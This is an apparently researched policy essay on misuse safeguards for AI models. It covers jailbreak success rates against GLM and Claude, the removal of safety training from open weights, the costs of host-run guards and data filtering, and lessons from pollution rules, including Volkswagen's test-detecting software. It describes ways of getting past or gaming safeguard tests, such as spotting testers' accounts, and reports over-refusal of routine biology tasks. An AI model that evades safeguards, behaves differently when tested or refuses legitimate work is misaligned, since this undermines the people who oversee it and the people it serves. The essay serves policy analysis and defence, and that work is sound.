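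In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and has a commercial reason to stress this difference, but the result is consistent with what CAISI and SaferAI found for GLM-5.2.

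### When open models refuse as well as closed ones

Not every test finds that open models are worse. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, ran a pilot in 2026 with 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 responses to requests for help with terrorism. Each request was a single text message with no jailbreak. The testers varied the user's stated purpose from openly harmful to benign.

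About a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would provide. The models refused 57% of requests outright and answered another 15% after warning that the request was dangerous. Changing only the stated purpose could raise the share of requests they helped with from 17% to 42%.

The safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The model from the Chinese developer MiniMax was close behind. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that safety did not depend mainly on whether a model was open or closed. A developer that trains its model carefully can release an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests about as well as a leading closed model, at least when the requests are direct.

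This conclusion rests on a pilot that included only four closed models, too few for a reliable comparison with open-weight models. Falcon3 is also far smaller than Claude and would be less useful to an attacker even if it agreed to help. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list and didn't test models as agents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of models working as agents. Both results can be true. GLM-5.2, for example, refused most openly malicious questions but none of CAISI's agent tasks.

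The pilot also included two open models whose safety training other people had removed, and these helped with 89% and 100% of the requests. Removing this training is cheap, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of such modified models are already available. A good score for the original weights is therefore weak evidence of how the versions that a determined attacker would choose will behave.

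### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can make this kind of tampering less useful by filtering out documents about dangerous subjects, such as dangerous biology, before training starts. If someone later strips out the model's refusals, it will respond to dangerous requests but lack the information needed to fulfill them.

Casper and colleagues describe a multi-stage filter that used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The developer runs the filter once, and its effect carries over to every copy of the weights. In the formula for the cost of a safeguard, filtering adds to F but leaves g at zero.

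Filtering training data can take much less computation than checking traffic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running the model takes about two. A filter that uses 1% of training computation therefore uses as much as a runtime safeguard with 1% overhead does in checking three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, that is about 44 trillion tokens of use. Fireworks, a large inference provider, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day across all its models, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

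The studies that Casper and colleagues review suggest that filtering lasts best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. Several studies found that it greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, though one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It works less well for narrow scientific topics or for general tendencies such as rudeness. Filtering is least promising for hacking, the area where GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 caused the most concern, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

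Even a good filter can't make a model permanently safe. Someone with enough new data and training can teach it the missing material, so filtering only makes misuse slower and more expensive. Filtering also has drawbacks besides the computation it uses. The filter that used less than 1% of training computation also removed many harmless documents. If a developer discovers a mistake only at the end of training, it may have to retrain the model from scratch. A developer also can't make an exception for a verified vaccine researcher, as it could with a runtime safeguard, because the model never learned the material.

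As with runtime safeguards, low cost hasn't led every developer to filter for dangerous biology or hacking. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's description of its filters, which lists hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement but doesn't mention either danger.

### What hosts run, and what it would cost them

There appears to be no public comparison of the safeguards that inference providers run by default or what they charge for them. Even the number of people using each provider is unclear. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source tracks where open models run.

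The UK institute's hacking tests offer limited evidence about whether hosts add safeguards. The institute ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro outside the developers' own services, and safeguards rarely interfered. If it rented access from other hosts, those hosts weren't blocking much offensive hacking work. But it may have run the models on its own machines, where it would have been responsible for any safeguards. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* similarly says that companies running GLM-5.2 themselves have to provide their own monitoring and enforce their own policies.

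A guard's price is easier to estimate. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, so a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 0.36 cents. Checking it with the rented guard model from the earlier example costs about 6% of that price, compared with 0.6% for Fable 5.1. If a probe screened the traffic first and sent only 5.5% of it to the guard, the cost would fall to about 0.3% of GLM-5.2's price.

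Some open models are so cheap that fully checking an answer could cost more than generating it. UK AISI estimated that a simulated network attack using 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A guard that read every token at $0.07 per million would cost $7. That figure is too high, because an agent sends much of the same text back to the model at each step, and the guard wouldn't have to read it again. But a host with very low prices still can't simply run a guard on everything.

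Large hosts are well placed to use the cheaper designs. Fireworks handles as much text in six hours as the large developer in the earlier cost table serves in a year, so spending $1 million a year to build a safeguard would add a negligible amount to its cost per token. Computation would cost far more: checking 40 trillion tokens a day at the guard's rental price would come to about $1 billion a year, while a cascade that sent on 5.5% of the traffic would cost about $56 million. Fireworks would pay less than these amounts if it ran the guard itself or skipped repeated text, but cheaper computation could still save a large host more than almost any other company.

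Price competition makes hosts less willing to pay for safeguards. Two hosts that offer GLM-5.2 sell nearly the same product, and customers can easily switch between them on a marketplace such as OpenRouter. Suppose each host earns $10 of profit on every $100 of sales. If one spends $6 of that on a full guard, it loses more than half its profit or has to charge more than its competitor. If it spends $0.30 on a cascade instead, it can keep the same profit by charging only slightly more.

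False refusals are harder to solve. A biologist who finds one host of GLM-5.2 too strict can get the same model from another host, while one who finds Claude too strict has to switch to a different model, which may be worse for the job. The loss from each false refusal, L in the cost formula, may therefore be larger for a host than for the developer of a closed model. Hosts would have good reason to offer a cheap guard as an option for schools and cautious businesses, but little reason to turn it on for everyone.

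### Whether hosts should have a duty to run safeguards

The case for legally requiring safeguards starts with competition between hosts. If every host in a market had to run a safeguard, none would lose customers to a rival in that market that ran without one. Hosts can see the text and the activations, and can close abusive accounts. The largest open models are also hard to run at home, so a duty on a limited number of companies could cover many users. Free guard models and published probe designs already exist, so hosts wouldn't have to invent the technology, though free guards are still poor at detecting some specialised threats.

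Tech Against Terrorism wants hosts to share responsibility with developers, and in particular to look into customers who run modified models at scale. A host could test each model that a customer uploads with a few hundred harmful requests, then question the customer if the model refuses none of them. This could be cheaper than checking every message, because the host would pay for one test per model, however many tokens the customer later used. But some people have legitimate reasons to use such models, such as studying how safety training fails.

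Small hosts could object to the fixed cost of setting up and testing a safeguard. Developers could help by publishing a trained probe with each new model, so that each host doesn't have to train its own. Lawmakers could also apply the duty only to the most capable models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a similar approach to publishing weights, with stricter conditions for more advanced models.

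Privacy is a stronger objection to safeguards run by hosts. According to UK AISI, one benefit of open models is that people can run them without sending any data back to the developer. A hospital or law firm may choose an open model for this reason. A host can check a message with a guard model and then delete it, so it can block harmful requests without keeping records, but it does need records to review accounts for patterns of misuse. Organisations with very sensitive data could still run the model on their own machines, though small ones often can't afford the hardware.

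Research would suffer less, because scientists who study a model's internal workings usually need the weights themselves, and a hosting company's filter wouldn't affect a copy on their own computers. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a release that let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Researchers who rent access would need an exemption to test how the model responds to harmful requests.

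The sharpest disagreement is about defence against hackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, said the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Delangue argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this argument overstated because attackers adapt faster. Papadatos says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

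Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can start using a new model immediately, while a hospital may take months to install an ordinary software update. A badly tuned filter would hurt the skilled defenders most, by blocking the kind of defensive work that models often refused in the student security competition. If hosts had to run safeguards, they would need a way to give verified security teams wider access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Checking credentials would add a cost that a cheaper classifier doesn't reduce.

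Attackers could also move to a host in a country without such a duty, or rent machines and run the weights themselves. The duty would mostly stop people who lack the money or skill to do that. It would have the most effect on the largest models, because someone who needs a model as large as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 has fewer places to run it. Someone who wants help with a simple scam can use a small model on a laptop, without any host.

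## Pollution rules that named a technology and rules that set a limit

A law that made hosts run safeguards would have to be either a technology rule, which requires a named method or device, or an outcome rule, which sets a result and lets the firm choose the method. The United States has used both kinds against air pollution, and for sulphur dioxide it switched from one to the other, so economists can compare what firms did under each.

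### The first sulphur dioxide limits

Sulphur dioxide from burning coal irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. London power stations had scrubbers in 1926, and the American government began paying for research on sulphur controls in 1955. Yet in 1971 American power plants had only three scrubbers in commercial operation. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) traces how a series of laws changed this.

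In 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set maximum concentrations of sulphur dioxide in outdoor air and told the states to plan how to meet them. In 1971, the EPA also limited emissions from new coal-fired plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU, a unit of heat. Both rules set a limit without naming a technology, so a plant could burn low-sulphur coal, wash some of the sulphur out of its coal or install a scrubber.

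The EPA had to base the limit for new plants on technology already shown to work, and power companies sued, arguing that scrubbers didn't qualify. Their complaint had some basis, since early scrubbers corroded and clogged, and workers sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite. The EPA paid for test plants to prove the technology, and the number of American companies selling scrubbers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s.

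Many power companies instead met the limits on outdoor air by building taller chimneys. The limits applied to concentrations in the air, so a company could comply by spreading its pollution rather than reducing it. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that companies built more than 400 tall stacks, many of them over 500 feet high. The air near the plants improved, but the sulfur dioxide came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away.

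### The requirement to remove 90%

Congress changed the approach in 1977. Under the resulting standard, a new plant had to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide it would otherwise emit, or 70% if its emissions were already low. Washing coal removed less than 30%, so the rule in effect required scrubbers at almost every new plant, although it was written as a percentage. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, explains that Congress wanted to protect miners in states with high-sulphur coal, who would lose work if plants could comply by buying cleaner coal from elsewhere.

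The table compares two new plants with illustrative coals. Emissions are in pounds per million BTU.

| | Low-sulphur coal | High-sulphur coal |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions without controls | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Removal needed to meet the 1971 limit | None | 80% |
| Removal needed under the later standard | 70% | 90% |
| Emissions under the later standard | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The scrubber at the plant with low-sulphur coal removes 0.7 pounds, compared with 5.4 pounds at the other plant. Even if the low-sulphur plant's scrubber is somewhat cheaper to build and run, it costs several times as much per ton removed.

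The standard applied only to new plants, which gave power companies a reason to keep their old ones running. Demand for scrubbers grew more slowly than their makers had expected. Inventors lost interest in washing coal, which could no longer satisfy the rule. They worked instead on dry scrubbers, a cheaper type that removed 80–90% of the sulfur dioxide. The cost of building a standard wet scrubber fell by half over about twenty years, mostly before 1990.

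### The cap and tradable allowances

In 1990, Congress repealed the 90% requirement and capped the industry's total emissions. The government gave power plants allowances, each permitting one ton of sulphur dioxide. Plants could sell allowances they didn't need or save them for later years, and had to buy more if they emitted more than their allowances covered. The system applied to the 263 most polluting generating units from 1995 and to about 3,200 units from 2000. The long-term cap was 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

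Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although they generated 25% more electricity from coal. Of the first 263 units, 52% complied mainly by switching to low-sulphur coal or blending it with their usual coal, and about 10% installed scrubbers. Estimates of the scrubbers' share of the early reductions range from 28%, in government figures that Schmalensee and Stavins report, to 45%, in a study that Popp cites.

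Low-sulphur coal was cheap partly because Congress, in an unrelated reform, had let railways set their own prices. The cost of carrying coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the early emissions reductions to this change. A rule that required scrubbers everywhere would have kept power companies from using the cheaper coal to comply.

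Early forecasts put the price of an allowance at $250 to $350 in the first phase, but it soon fell to around $100. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude from several studies that trading saved between 15% and 90% of what conventional rules would have cost. The range is wide because the studies compare trading with different conventional rules, and cheap coal would have reduced the cost of some of those rules too.

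Trading also let companies put off large purchases. Grover (2012), in *The "advancedness" of knowledge in pollution-saving technological change*, analysed more than 16,000 yearly statements by plant operators on how they were complying. Between 1996 and 2005, 86% of units never changed how they complied. An employee of one power company told Grover that the company had switched fuels early and planned to save up to 2 million tons of allowances so it could delay buying scrubbers until the technology matured. The threshold model predicts this kind of waiting.

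### Whether trading produced better scrubbers

In theory, trading rewards inventions that the 90% requirement didn't. Suppose a plant would emit 100,000 tons a year without a scrubber. Its owner would gain nothing under the requirement from removing 95% instead of 90%, but under trading the extra 5,000 tons removed would free 5,000 allowances, worth $500,000 a year at $100 each. The low price weakened this incentive, since the same allowances would have been worth $1.5 million at the forecast price of $300.

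Popp tested the theory with data on 180 scrubbers that American coal plants started up between 1973 and 1997. He measured efficiency as the percentage of sulphur dioxide that each scrubber removed.

| Federal rule that applied | Below 90% | Exactly 90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (construction began before August 1971) | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 1971 limit | 44 | 23 | 13 |
| 90% requirement | 16 | 18 | 7 |
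| 1990 law | 1 | 3 | 22 |

Under the 90% requirement, the largest group of scrubbers removed exactly 90%. Of the 16 that removed less, 14 were at plants required to remove only 70%. After 1990, most scrubbers removed 95% or more.

Popp then related each scrubber's efficiency to the stock of patents on sulphur dioxide control in the year the scrubber started up, weighting patents by age as in the later study of boilers. Popp counted patents from 1990 onwards separately and allowed for coal prices and the rules each plant faced. An average patent from before 1990 raised the efficiency of new scrubbers by a negligible 0.0003 percentage points after four years, while one from the 1990s raised it by 0.024 points. With about 66 patents a year, each year's inventions added 1.6 points.

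Four years after it was granted, an average older patent cut a scrubber's running costs by about $4,100 a year, compared with $6,400 for a patent from the 1990s. The average scrubber cost $3.05 million a year to run, so the 71 or so patents from a typical year of the 1980s reduced that by roughly 9%. Inventors working under the 90% requirement made compliance cheaper, which benefited power companies or scrubber makers but didn't make the air any cleaner.

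Taylor and colleagues rate emissions trading much less favourably. By their count, inventors filed almost no patents on sulphur dioxide control before the late 1960s and at least 76 a year after 1970. The highest counts came in 1978, 1979, 1988 and 1992. Popp also found that these patents fell as a share of all American patents and didn't recover after 1990.

Congress passed no new law around the 1988 peak, but it had seriously debated an acid rain bill in 1987. Experts told Taylor and colleagues that inventors were preparing for the bill. Many expected old plants to need cheap equipment that removed a moderate share of the gas. The 1990 law instead let old plants comply with low-sulphur coal and a few highly effective scrubbers, and the expected market for the cheaper equipment disappeared.

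Taylor and colleagues also marked the years in which they thought inventors would be responding to a law or a serious bill. These years explained 64% of the variation in a carefully selected set of patents and 39% in a broader set, where public research spending explained only 4%. The fit probably looks better than it is because the researchers used their own judgement to choose the years, but the contrast with research spending is large. Governments that fund research and delay regulation until the technology matures may therefore wait a long time.

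The best scrubbers already removed 95% by 1989, so plants in the 1990s may have bought better equipment that already existed. Popp checked for this by assuming that patents take 17 years to have their full effect, and the older patents still made almost no difference. But only 26 of the scrubbers date from the 1990s, and the stock of recent patents grew each year for every plant alike, so the study can't cleanly separate the effect of new inventions from whatever else changed in that decade. There is good evidence that the 90% requirement discouraged plants from buying better scrubbers, and weaker evidence that it discouraged engineers from inventing them.

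Calel observes in *Adopt or Innovate* that past trading programmes reduced pollution mainly through techniques that were already available. Taylor and colleagues add the legal scholar David Driesen's argument that trading encourages plants with low costs to cut more than their share of pollution but gives plants with high costs an equal reason to cut less, so fewer firms look for improvements. Taylor and colleagues would prefer a strict limit, reviewed about every five years, that each plant has to meet itself by any method.

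### The phasing out of lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, a measure of how well fuel resists igniting too early in the engine. Lead harms children's mental development and raises adults' blood pressure. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes how the EPA reduced lead in petrol in stages. All the limits were outcome rules, but only some let refineries trade rights to use lead.

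| From | Limit in grams of lead per gallon | How a refinery could comply |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5 on average across all petrol, with looser limits for small refineries | On its own |
| November 1982 | 1.1 in leaded petrol | On its own or by buying credits |
| July 1985 | 0.5 in leaded petrol | The same, or by saving credits for later |
| January 1986 | 0.1 in leaded petrol | With bought or saved credits until the end of 1987 |
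| January 1988 | 0.1 in leaded petrol | On its own |

The EPA designed the first limit to encourage refineries to make unleaded petrol. A refinery whose output was 60% unleaded could put 1.25 grams of lead in each gallon of the rest and still average 0.5 grams per gallon across its whole output.

Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, studied how 378 American refineries responded between 1971 and 1995. They looked at isomerisation, a process that rearranges molecules in petrol to raise its octane without lead. Sixty-three refineries installed it in that period. Like Popp's boiler study, the paper uses a hazard model.

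Making the rules 10% stricter raised a refinery's yearly chance of installing isomerisation by about 40%. A 10% fall in equipment prices was associated with a 23% rise in that chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Kerr and Newell conclude that the lead rules can explain virtually all of the adoption, which fits Popp's results for boilers.

Trading changed which refineries installed the equipment. Kerr and Newell used trading records to estimate how likely each refinery was to sell credits, a sign that it could remove lead cheaply. Their results imply that, under equally strict rules, trading cut the adoption rate by about 92% for a refinery with a 20% chance of being a seller and left it unchanged for one with an 80% chance. Refineries with high costs bought credits instead of equipment, so the industry avoided some of its most expensive investments. Newell and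 Rogers point out that the study didn't test whether trading increased adoption overall, and that a limit on each refinery could have led to more installations at a higher total cost.

Kerr and Newell also class 1971–1978 as a flexible period because refineries could choose how much lead to use, although there was no trading then, so the comparison isn't purely between trading and individual limits. But when they tried other dates for the change in behaviour during the 1980s, a change at the end of 1987, when trading stopped, fitted the data best.

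Small refineries found it hardest to comply because they often lacked the equipment to replace lead. A refinery that already had a catalytic reformer, another machine for raising octane, was about six times more likely to add isomerisation than one without. The EPA at first gave small refineries looser limits, up to 2.65 grams per gallon for the smallest, and phased these out by mid-1983. Trading then let them delay compliance by buying credits from larger competitors. This left them better off than a uniform limit would have, but many of the smallest closed anyway. Some of those had depended on federal oil price controls, which ended in 1981.

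By mid-1987, refineries were trading rights to more than half of the lead they used. Newell and Rogers estimate that trading and saving credits saved the industry hundreds of millions of dollars, though nobody kept full records of prices. The rules on refineries account for about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. The rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol.

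The flexibility also attracted businesses that the EPA hadn't planned for. Because the limit applied to each gallon, anyone who added alcohol to leaded petrol could earn credits. For example, a blender who mixed 900 gallons of petrol at the 1.1-gram limit with 100 gallons of alcohol had 1,000 gallons, which were allowed to contain 1,100 grams of lead but contained only 990. The blender could sell the other 110 grams as credits. The EPA had expected reports from about 250 refineries. By early 1985, 300 blenders were reporting too, and their number doubled within a year. Blending was a cheap way to reduce lead, but the blenders' reports had so many errors that they disrupted the EPA's computer system for checking them.

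Some firms claimed credits for petrol they had never made. A false credit could be sold several times before anyone noticed, and by then the seller might have disappeared. The EPA had expected a few violations by large refiners but found many by small ones. By the end of 1986, it had issued 71 notices of violation with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. After it began auditing suspect firms, it issued 17 notices in 1987, with proposed penalties of more than $54 million.

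### A limit that car makers could not yet meet

In 1970, Congress also ordered car makers to cut carbon monoxide and unburned fuel in exhaust by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No car in mass production at the time could meet these limits. Congress based them on how clean it wanted the air to be, and expected the deadline to force companies to invent a way to meet them.

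Most carmakers chose the catalytic converter, in which exhaust passes over a thin layer of platinum or a similar metal that helps carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen. Inventors had built converters in the 1950s, but lead in petrol ruined them. The EPA therefore required most petrol stations to offer unleaded fuel from July 1974. Honda instead sold a 1975 Civic with an engine that burned fuel cleanly enough not to need a converter. A rule requiring converters would not have allowed this.

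The companies still missed the original deadlines. The EPA granted a one-year delay in 1973 and set interim limits, which were strict enough that most new American cars had converters by the 1975 model year. Congress later postponed the full limits on unburned fuel and carbon monoxide until 1980 and 1981, and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides. By then, car makers had developed a converter that reduced all three pollutants, using a sensor and a small computer to maintain the right mixture of air and fuel.

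The law allowed a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that broke the limits, more than most new cars cost at the time. Such a fine could have shut down the industry, so the companies could reasonably doubt that any government would impose it. The limits did produce a new technology, but only because Congress and the EPA kept pressing the companies to comply while repeatedly postponing the deadlines.

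### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that detected this test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't turn. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, which saved fuel and reduced wear. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

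Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in 2014 by driving two Volkswagen models with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year, then admitted the deception in September 2015, when the EPA threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of the cost of buying back or repairing cars.

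Volkswagen's cars already had pollution-control equipment, so a rule requiring such equipment wouldn't have stopped the cheating. Regulators needed to measure emissions in ordinary driving, and the European Union added a road test for new models in 2017.

### When each kind of rule worked

Rules that set a limit worked best when the government could measure emissions continuously and at their source. Under the 1990 law, instruments in the chimneys recorded each plant's sulphur dioxide emissions. The rules that firms got around relied on a proxy, such as the quality of the air near a plant or a car's exhaust during a test that the carmaker knew in advance.

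When measurement was impractical, a technology rule could be the better choice. Officials couldn't check what millions of drivers put in their tanks, so the EPA required cars with catalytic converters to have filler openings that fit only unleaded petrol nozzles. Some drivers still found ways to use cheaper leaded fuel, but the smaller openings made this harder without inspections.

Firms could gain from trading only if their costs differed, but each additional participant was one more for regulators to check. The sulphur dioxide programme covered a known list of large plants and gave each a fixed number of allowances, while the lead programme let almost any business that blended petrol create credits. Newell and Rogers suggest that limiting who could take part, or fixing the number of credits, would have prevented much of the trouble but excluded some cheap ways to reduce lead.

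Rapid technical change favoured rules that set a limit, provided that someone could update them. The 90% requirement stayed the same while the best scrubbers reached 95%. But the 1990 cap was also hard to change. Later research found that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were far more harmful than Congress had known. Schmalensee and Stavins give estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year for the programme's benefits, almost all of them to health, and $0.5 billion to $2 billion for its costs. This was a strong case for a lower cap, but the EPA had no legal power to set one. When the agency tried to tighten the limits through other parts of the law, states and power companies sued, and a court ruled against the agency in 2008. The price of an allowance fell from over $1,200 in 2005 to 56 cents in 2012. For lead, by contrast, the EPA could tighten the limit itself, and cut it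 from 1.1 grams to 0.1 within about six months.

Finally, both kinds of rule needed a penalty that firms believed they would face. A power plant owed $2,000 for each ton it emitted without an allowance, about twenty times the price of an allowance in the early years, and nearly every plant complied. Under a technology rule, an inspector can easily see whether a plant has a scrubber, but also has to find out whether the plant runs it properly between inspections.

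## Whether safeguard rules should set outcomes or name technologies

Inspectors can measure the sulphur dioxide from a power plant's chimney, but they have no similar way to count the attacks that an AI model has helped with, so they need something else to check. Besides a technology rule or an outcome rule, a government that wants AI companies to run safeguards could choose a management-based rule, under which inspectors check whether a company follows a risk plan that it wrote itself.

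### Three drafts of one rule

Suppose a company offers the public a capable language model through an app and an API. The table gives three versions of a rule to stop people from using the model for help with biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The numbers are illustrative.

| Kind of rule | Draft text |
|---|---|
| Technology rule | The company must run a classifier on every input and output, and block each message that the classifier flags as help with a listed weapon or attack. |
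| Outcome rule | Qualified testers must not find a universal jailbreak within 100 expert hours in any of the three domains. The service may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate requests in each domain. |
| Management-based rule | The company must write and publish a plan that identifies how people could misuse the service and how it will prevent this. It must follow the plan, test its safeguards, keep records and revise the plan every year. |

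Compliance is easiest to check under the technology rule. An official can compare the number of messages in the company's logs with the number of classifier scores, then send a few hundred harmful requests to confirm that the classifier blocks some of them. To enforce the outcome rule, the government needs skilled attackers, a list of forbidden questions, and a way to grade the answers. Under the management-based rule, an auditor reads the plan, asks for test results and other records, and interviews staff to find out whether they follow the plan.

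The next table estimates what each rule would cost the two firms from the earlier example. The large firm serves 10 trillion tokens a year and builds its own guard model for $1 million a year. The small firm serves 10 billion tokens a year and spends $20,000 adapting a free guard model. Testers cost $200 an hour. A plan with an outside audit costs the large firm $500,000 a year and the small one $50,000. These figures are again illustrative and leave out false refusals.

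| Rule | Large firm, per year | Large firm, per million tokens | Small firm, per year | Small firm, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: guard model on all traffic | $1.7 million | $0.17 | $20,700 | $2.07 |
| Outcome: one round of tests | $60,000 | $0.006 | $60,000 | $6.00 |
| Management: plan and audit | $500,000 | $0.05 | $50,000 | $5.00 |

The outcome rule looks cheap for the large firm because the table includes only the cost of the test, not the cost of a safeguard that can pass it. Free guard models did poorly on LatchBio's biology problems, so to pass, the small firm would probably have to build its own safeguard, at about $100 per million tokens. It would more likely stop running its own model and build its product on one from OpenAI or Anthropic. That might reduce misuse, but it would also leave the market to fewer companies.

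A company could meet any of these rules without making its service much safer. Under the technology rule, it could set the threshold so high that the classifier flags almost nothing. Shieldstral caught none of LatchBio's 33 concealed threats at its most accurate threshold, and a company using that threshold would still comply. The government could also require a minimum detection rate, but that would make the rule an outcome rule, and someone would have to measure the rate.

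A company facing the outcome rule could identify the testers' accounts and apply stricter settings to them, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory emissions tests. Inspectors would need to use ordinary customer accounts and open new ones when the company bans them, as a real attacker would. Under the management-based rule, a company could buy a template from a consultant and ignore it, or write a plan that requires very little and follow it exactly.

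Rules that name technologies also become outdated sooner than rules that set outcomes. A technology rule written in early 2025 might have copied the best system of the time and required full-sized classifiers on all inputs and outputs. A year later, Anthropic's cheaper system would have violated that rule, because it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Companies would still be paying around $24 for safeguards for every $100 of serving costs, when they could pay $1. Looser wording would allow a company to use a probe as its classifier, but it might also allow a list of forbidden words.

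An outcome rule lets companies switch to a better safeguard without asking permission. It still needs updating as attackers improve, because expert attackers will achieve more in 100 hours with next year's tools. A company can revise its own plan at any time, which makes it easy to strengthen the plan but just as easy to weaken it.

### Hours of expert work as a measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes the kind of figures an outcome rule would need. The institute's testers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. They needed over 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new method.

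Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and biology is one of the most heavily defended domains, but the figures give a rough idea of where a threshold could be set. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a rule allowing none would have taken all of those systems off the market. The second system would have passed a five-hour threshold and the first would have failed it. Both would have failed the draft's 100-hour threshold.

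A rule would also have to specify the subject area being tested and the interface testers use. The institute needed much more time to break one model's safeguards for biology than for other subjects, and some interfaces leave out part of the protection. A regulator can't rely on a model's general ability to judge its resistance to attack, because ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance in data from a public attack competition. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort and money developers put into their defences.

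Luck affects the result too. Suppose a tester has the same chance of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work, and needs T hours on average. The chance that a system survives a test of H hours is

P = e^(−H/T)

The table applies this to a 100-hour test.

| Average time to find a jailbreak | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 27 hours | 2% |
| 100 hours | 37% |
| 300 hours | 72% |
| 1,000 hours | 90% |

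A system that takes 300 hours to break on average would fail the test more than a quarter of the time. One that takes 100 hours would pass more than a third of the time. If its developer could run the test five times with new testers each time, it would have a 90% chance of passing at least once. A rule therefore has to limit repeat tests or count all the results together.

Longer tests are more reliable. If testers find nothing in 300 hours, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the average is at least 100 hours, because e^(−3) is about 5%. Testing all three domains this thoroughly would take 900 hours and cost $180,000, three times as much as the test in the draft.

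Real testers don't find jailbreaks at a constant rate, because they learn from their failures. One person working for 100 hours tests a safeguard harder than 100 people working for one hour each, so the rule should specify hours per tester as well as the total. It should also specify the tools, because a tester can leave a hundred AI agents running overnight while using very little expert time.

### Attempts, dollars and false refusals

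A regulator could instead count vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but this number is far below one for well-defended systems. Anthropic's testers found about 0.019 serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries in its older design and 0.009 in the exchange classifier that replaced it. At those rates, testers would need roughly 2.5 million queries on each system to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate had halved. They could also lower the rate without any change in the safeguard by adding weak attacks to the test.

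The dollar figures in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* are easier to reproduce because software generates the attacks. A regulator could use this kind of automated test as a first screen. If a beginner's toolkit breaks a model for $58, the regulator could reject the model without 100 hours of expert work.

But a dollar threshold loses its meaning as computing gets cheaper. If the price of running the attacks halves every year, an attack that costs $14,000 today will cost $3,500 in two years against the same safeguard. The regulator would have to adjust the threshold regularly or express it as a number of attempts.

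Industry groups have begun to standardise such tests. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces a benchmark that measures the Resilience Gap, the difference between a model's safety in normal use and under attack. The gap would be a poor legal limit by itself, because a less safe model can have a smaller gap. A model that gives safe answers 60% of the time normally and 55% under attack has a gap of 5 points, while a much safer model that drops from 99% to 85% has a gap of 14.

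The effect of the ceiling on false refusals depends on which requests count toward it. If biology makes up 1% of a service's traffic and the service blocks all of it, the overall refusal rate is only about 1%, so the draft sets a separate ceiling for each field. Test sets that contain both dangerous and harmless requests already exist. Scale AI's *Fortress*, for example, pairs dangerous requests with harmless versions, so a developer can't score well by refusing everything.

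Someone still has to decide which requests are legitimate, and Anthropic and a virologist would disagree about many of the blocked ones. In the BioSecBench-Refusal tests, even the least restrictive product refused 7% of routine biology tasks, so no product tested would have met a 5% ceiling on refusals. Those tasks were unusually difficult, but a company challenging a failed test could make the same objection to almost any set of tasks.

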